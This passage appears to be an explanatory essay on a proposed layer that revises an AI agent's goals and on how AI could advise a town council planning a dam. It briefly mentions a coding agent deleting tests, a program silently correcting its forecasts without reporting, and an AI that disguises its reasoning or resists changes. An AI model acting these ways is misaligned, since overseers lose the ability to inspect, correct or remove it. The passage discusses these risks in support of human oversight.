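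Chang's layer must take into account how far ahead to count consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses nobody can undo. For the dam, this would mean looking decades ahead, counting the interests of the town downstream, and treating the loss of the valley as permanent. One component rewrites the goal to account for these considerations. Another checks whether the plan is acceptable under rules set by a legitimate authority. A third handles conflicts by choosing a reversible step, asking people to decide, or refusing. The fourth lets people revise the layer's rules.

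Chang keeps separate ratings for matters such as irreversibility and the coverage of affected people, because a single score would let an agent trade one away for another. In this respect the layer resembles fixed limits on an agent's options. Chang also wants to make some rules hard to change, much as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before he could hear the Sirens. This could stop a company from removing a safeguard when a rival gets ahead. It could also lock in a mistake, so someone has to decide which rules to protect this way.

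The coding agent example shows how easily such a layer could miss something. If the repository keeps old versions, the owners can restore the deleted tests, so a check for irreversible loss might let the deletion through. The layer would then have to catch it by checking whether people can still inspect what happened. Even the rewritten goal can leave something out, such as the fish.

The layer is still a proposal, and Chang gives no formulas for the ratings and no test results. He accepts that it can be hard to tell whether an authority is legitimate. In one of the cases, an employee discovers that her institution is defrauding the public. A layer that followed the institution's official rules would help keep the fraud secret.

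### Helping people to judge

AI can also advise the people who set the goals. A council can go wrong by planning badly or by asking the wrong question, and AI is better placed to help with the planning than with the question. It can read every objection to a dam, find towns that built similar ones, and simulate how residents, farmers and the town downstream might respond. People already run simulation exercises for wars and disasters, and AI could make them cheap enough for a town.

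Asking the wrong question is harder to fix. Suppose the council asks how to generate more electricity when the real problem is that the houses have no insulation. A program that improves the generation plan will give the council a better answer to the wrong question, and might delay anyone asking the right one. If the program corrects its demand forecast every winter without reporting it, nobody sees the repeated errors that could have led an engineer to check the insulation. The council could ask the program to report each correction and suggest what might explain them all. These are reasons to expect AI advice to help, but a trial would be needed to show whether councils that used it made better decisions.

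### What people can hand over

Detecting anomalies is the easiest of these jobs to delegate, because people can test how well a program does it. A company can plant 100 known faults in ordinary work and count how many the program finds. If it finds 90, the company has some idea how far to trust it with similar faults, but not with kinds that nobody thought to plant.

A program can also list effects that a goal leaves out. People can check most items quickly, and a wrong one only wastes a little time. A missing one is much harder to notice, so the council should also ask the people who fish in the river what is missing. If the list has 4,000 items, someone must judge which ones matter enough for the councillors to read.

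Letting a program propose revisions gives it more influence. If it offers the council three designs for a dam, it has left out the option of keeping the river as it is. The council can require every set of options to include leaving things as they are, and can test a new rule on last year's decisions before using it on this year's.

Deciding what matters is different, because there is no agreed answer to test the program against. The program might correctly predict that 60% of residents would give up the valley for cheaper electricity. That would be useful to know, but it would not settle what the town owes the other 40%, and some residents might change their minds after talking to their neighbours. Weber's objection to Solvay applies here too, because the program would need coefficients for power and parkland.

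People already let councillors make such judgements for them, but voters can question a councillor, compare her reasons with her record, and remove her. A program would need to be just as open to questioning and as easy to remove, which is difficult to ensure if it can disguise its reasoning or resist changes. Until then, the program could look for faults, list what the plan leaves out and draft alternatives, and the council could vote on them. The program would have to wait for the vote before building anything, even though its calculations would finish sooner.
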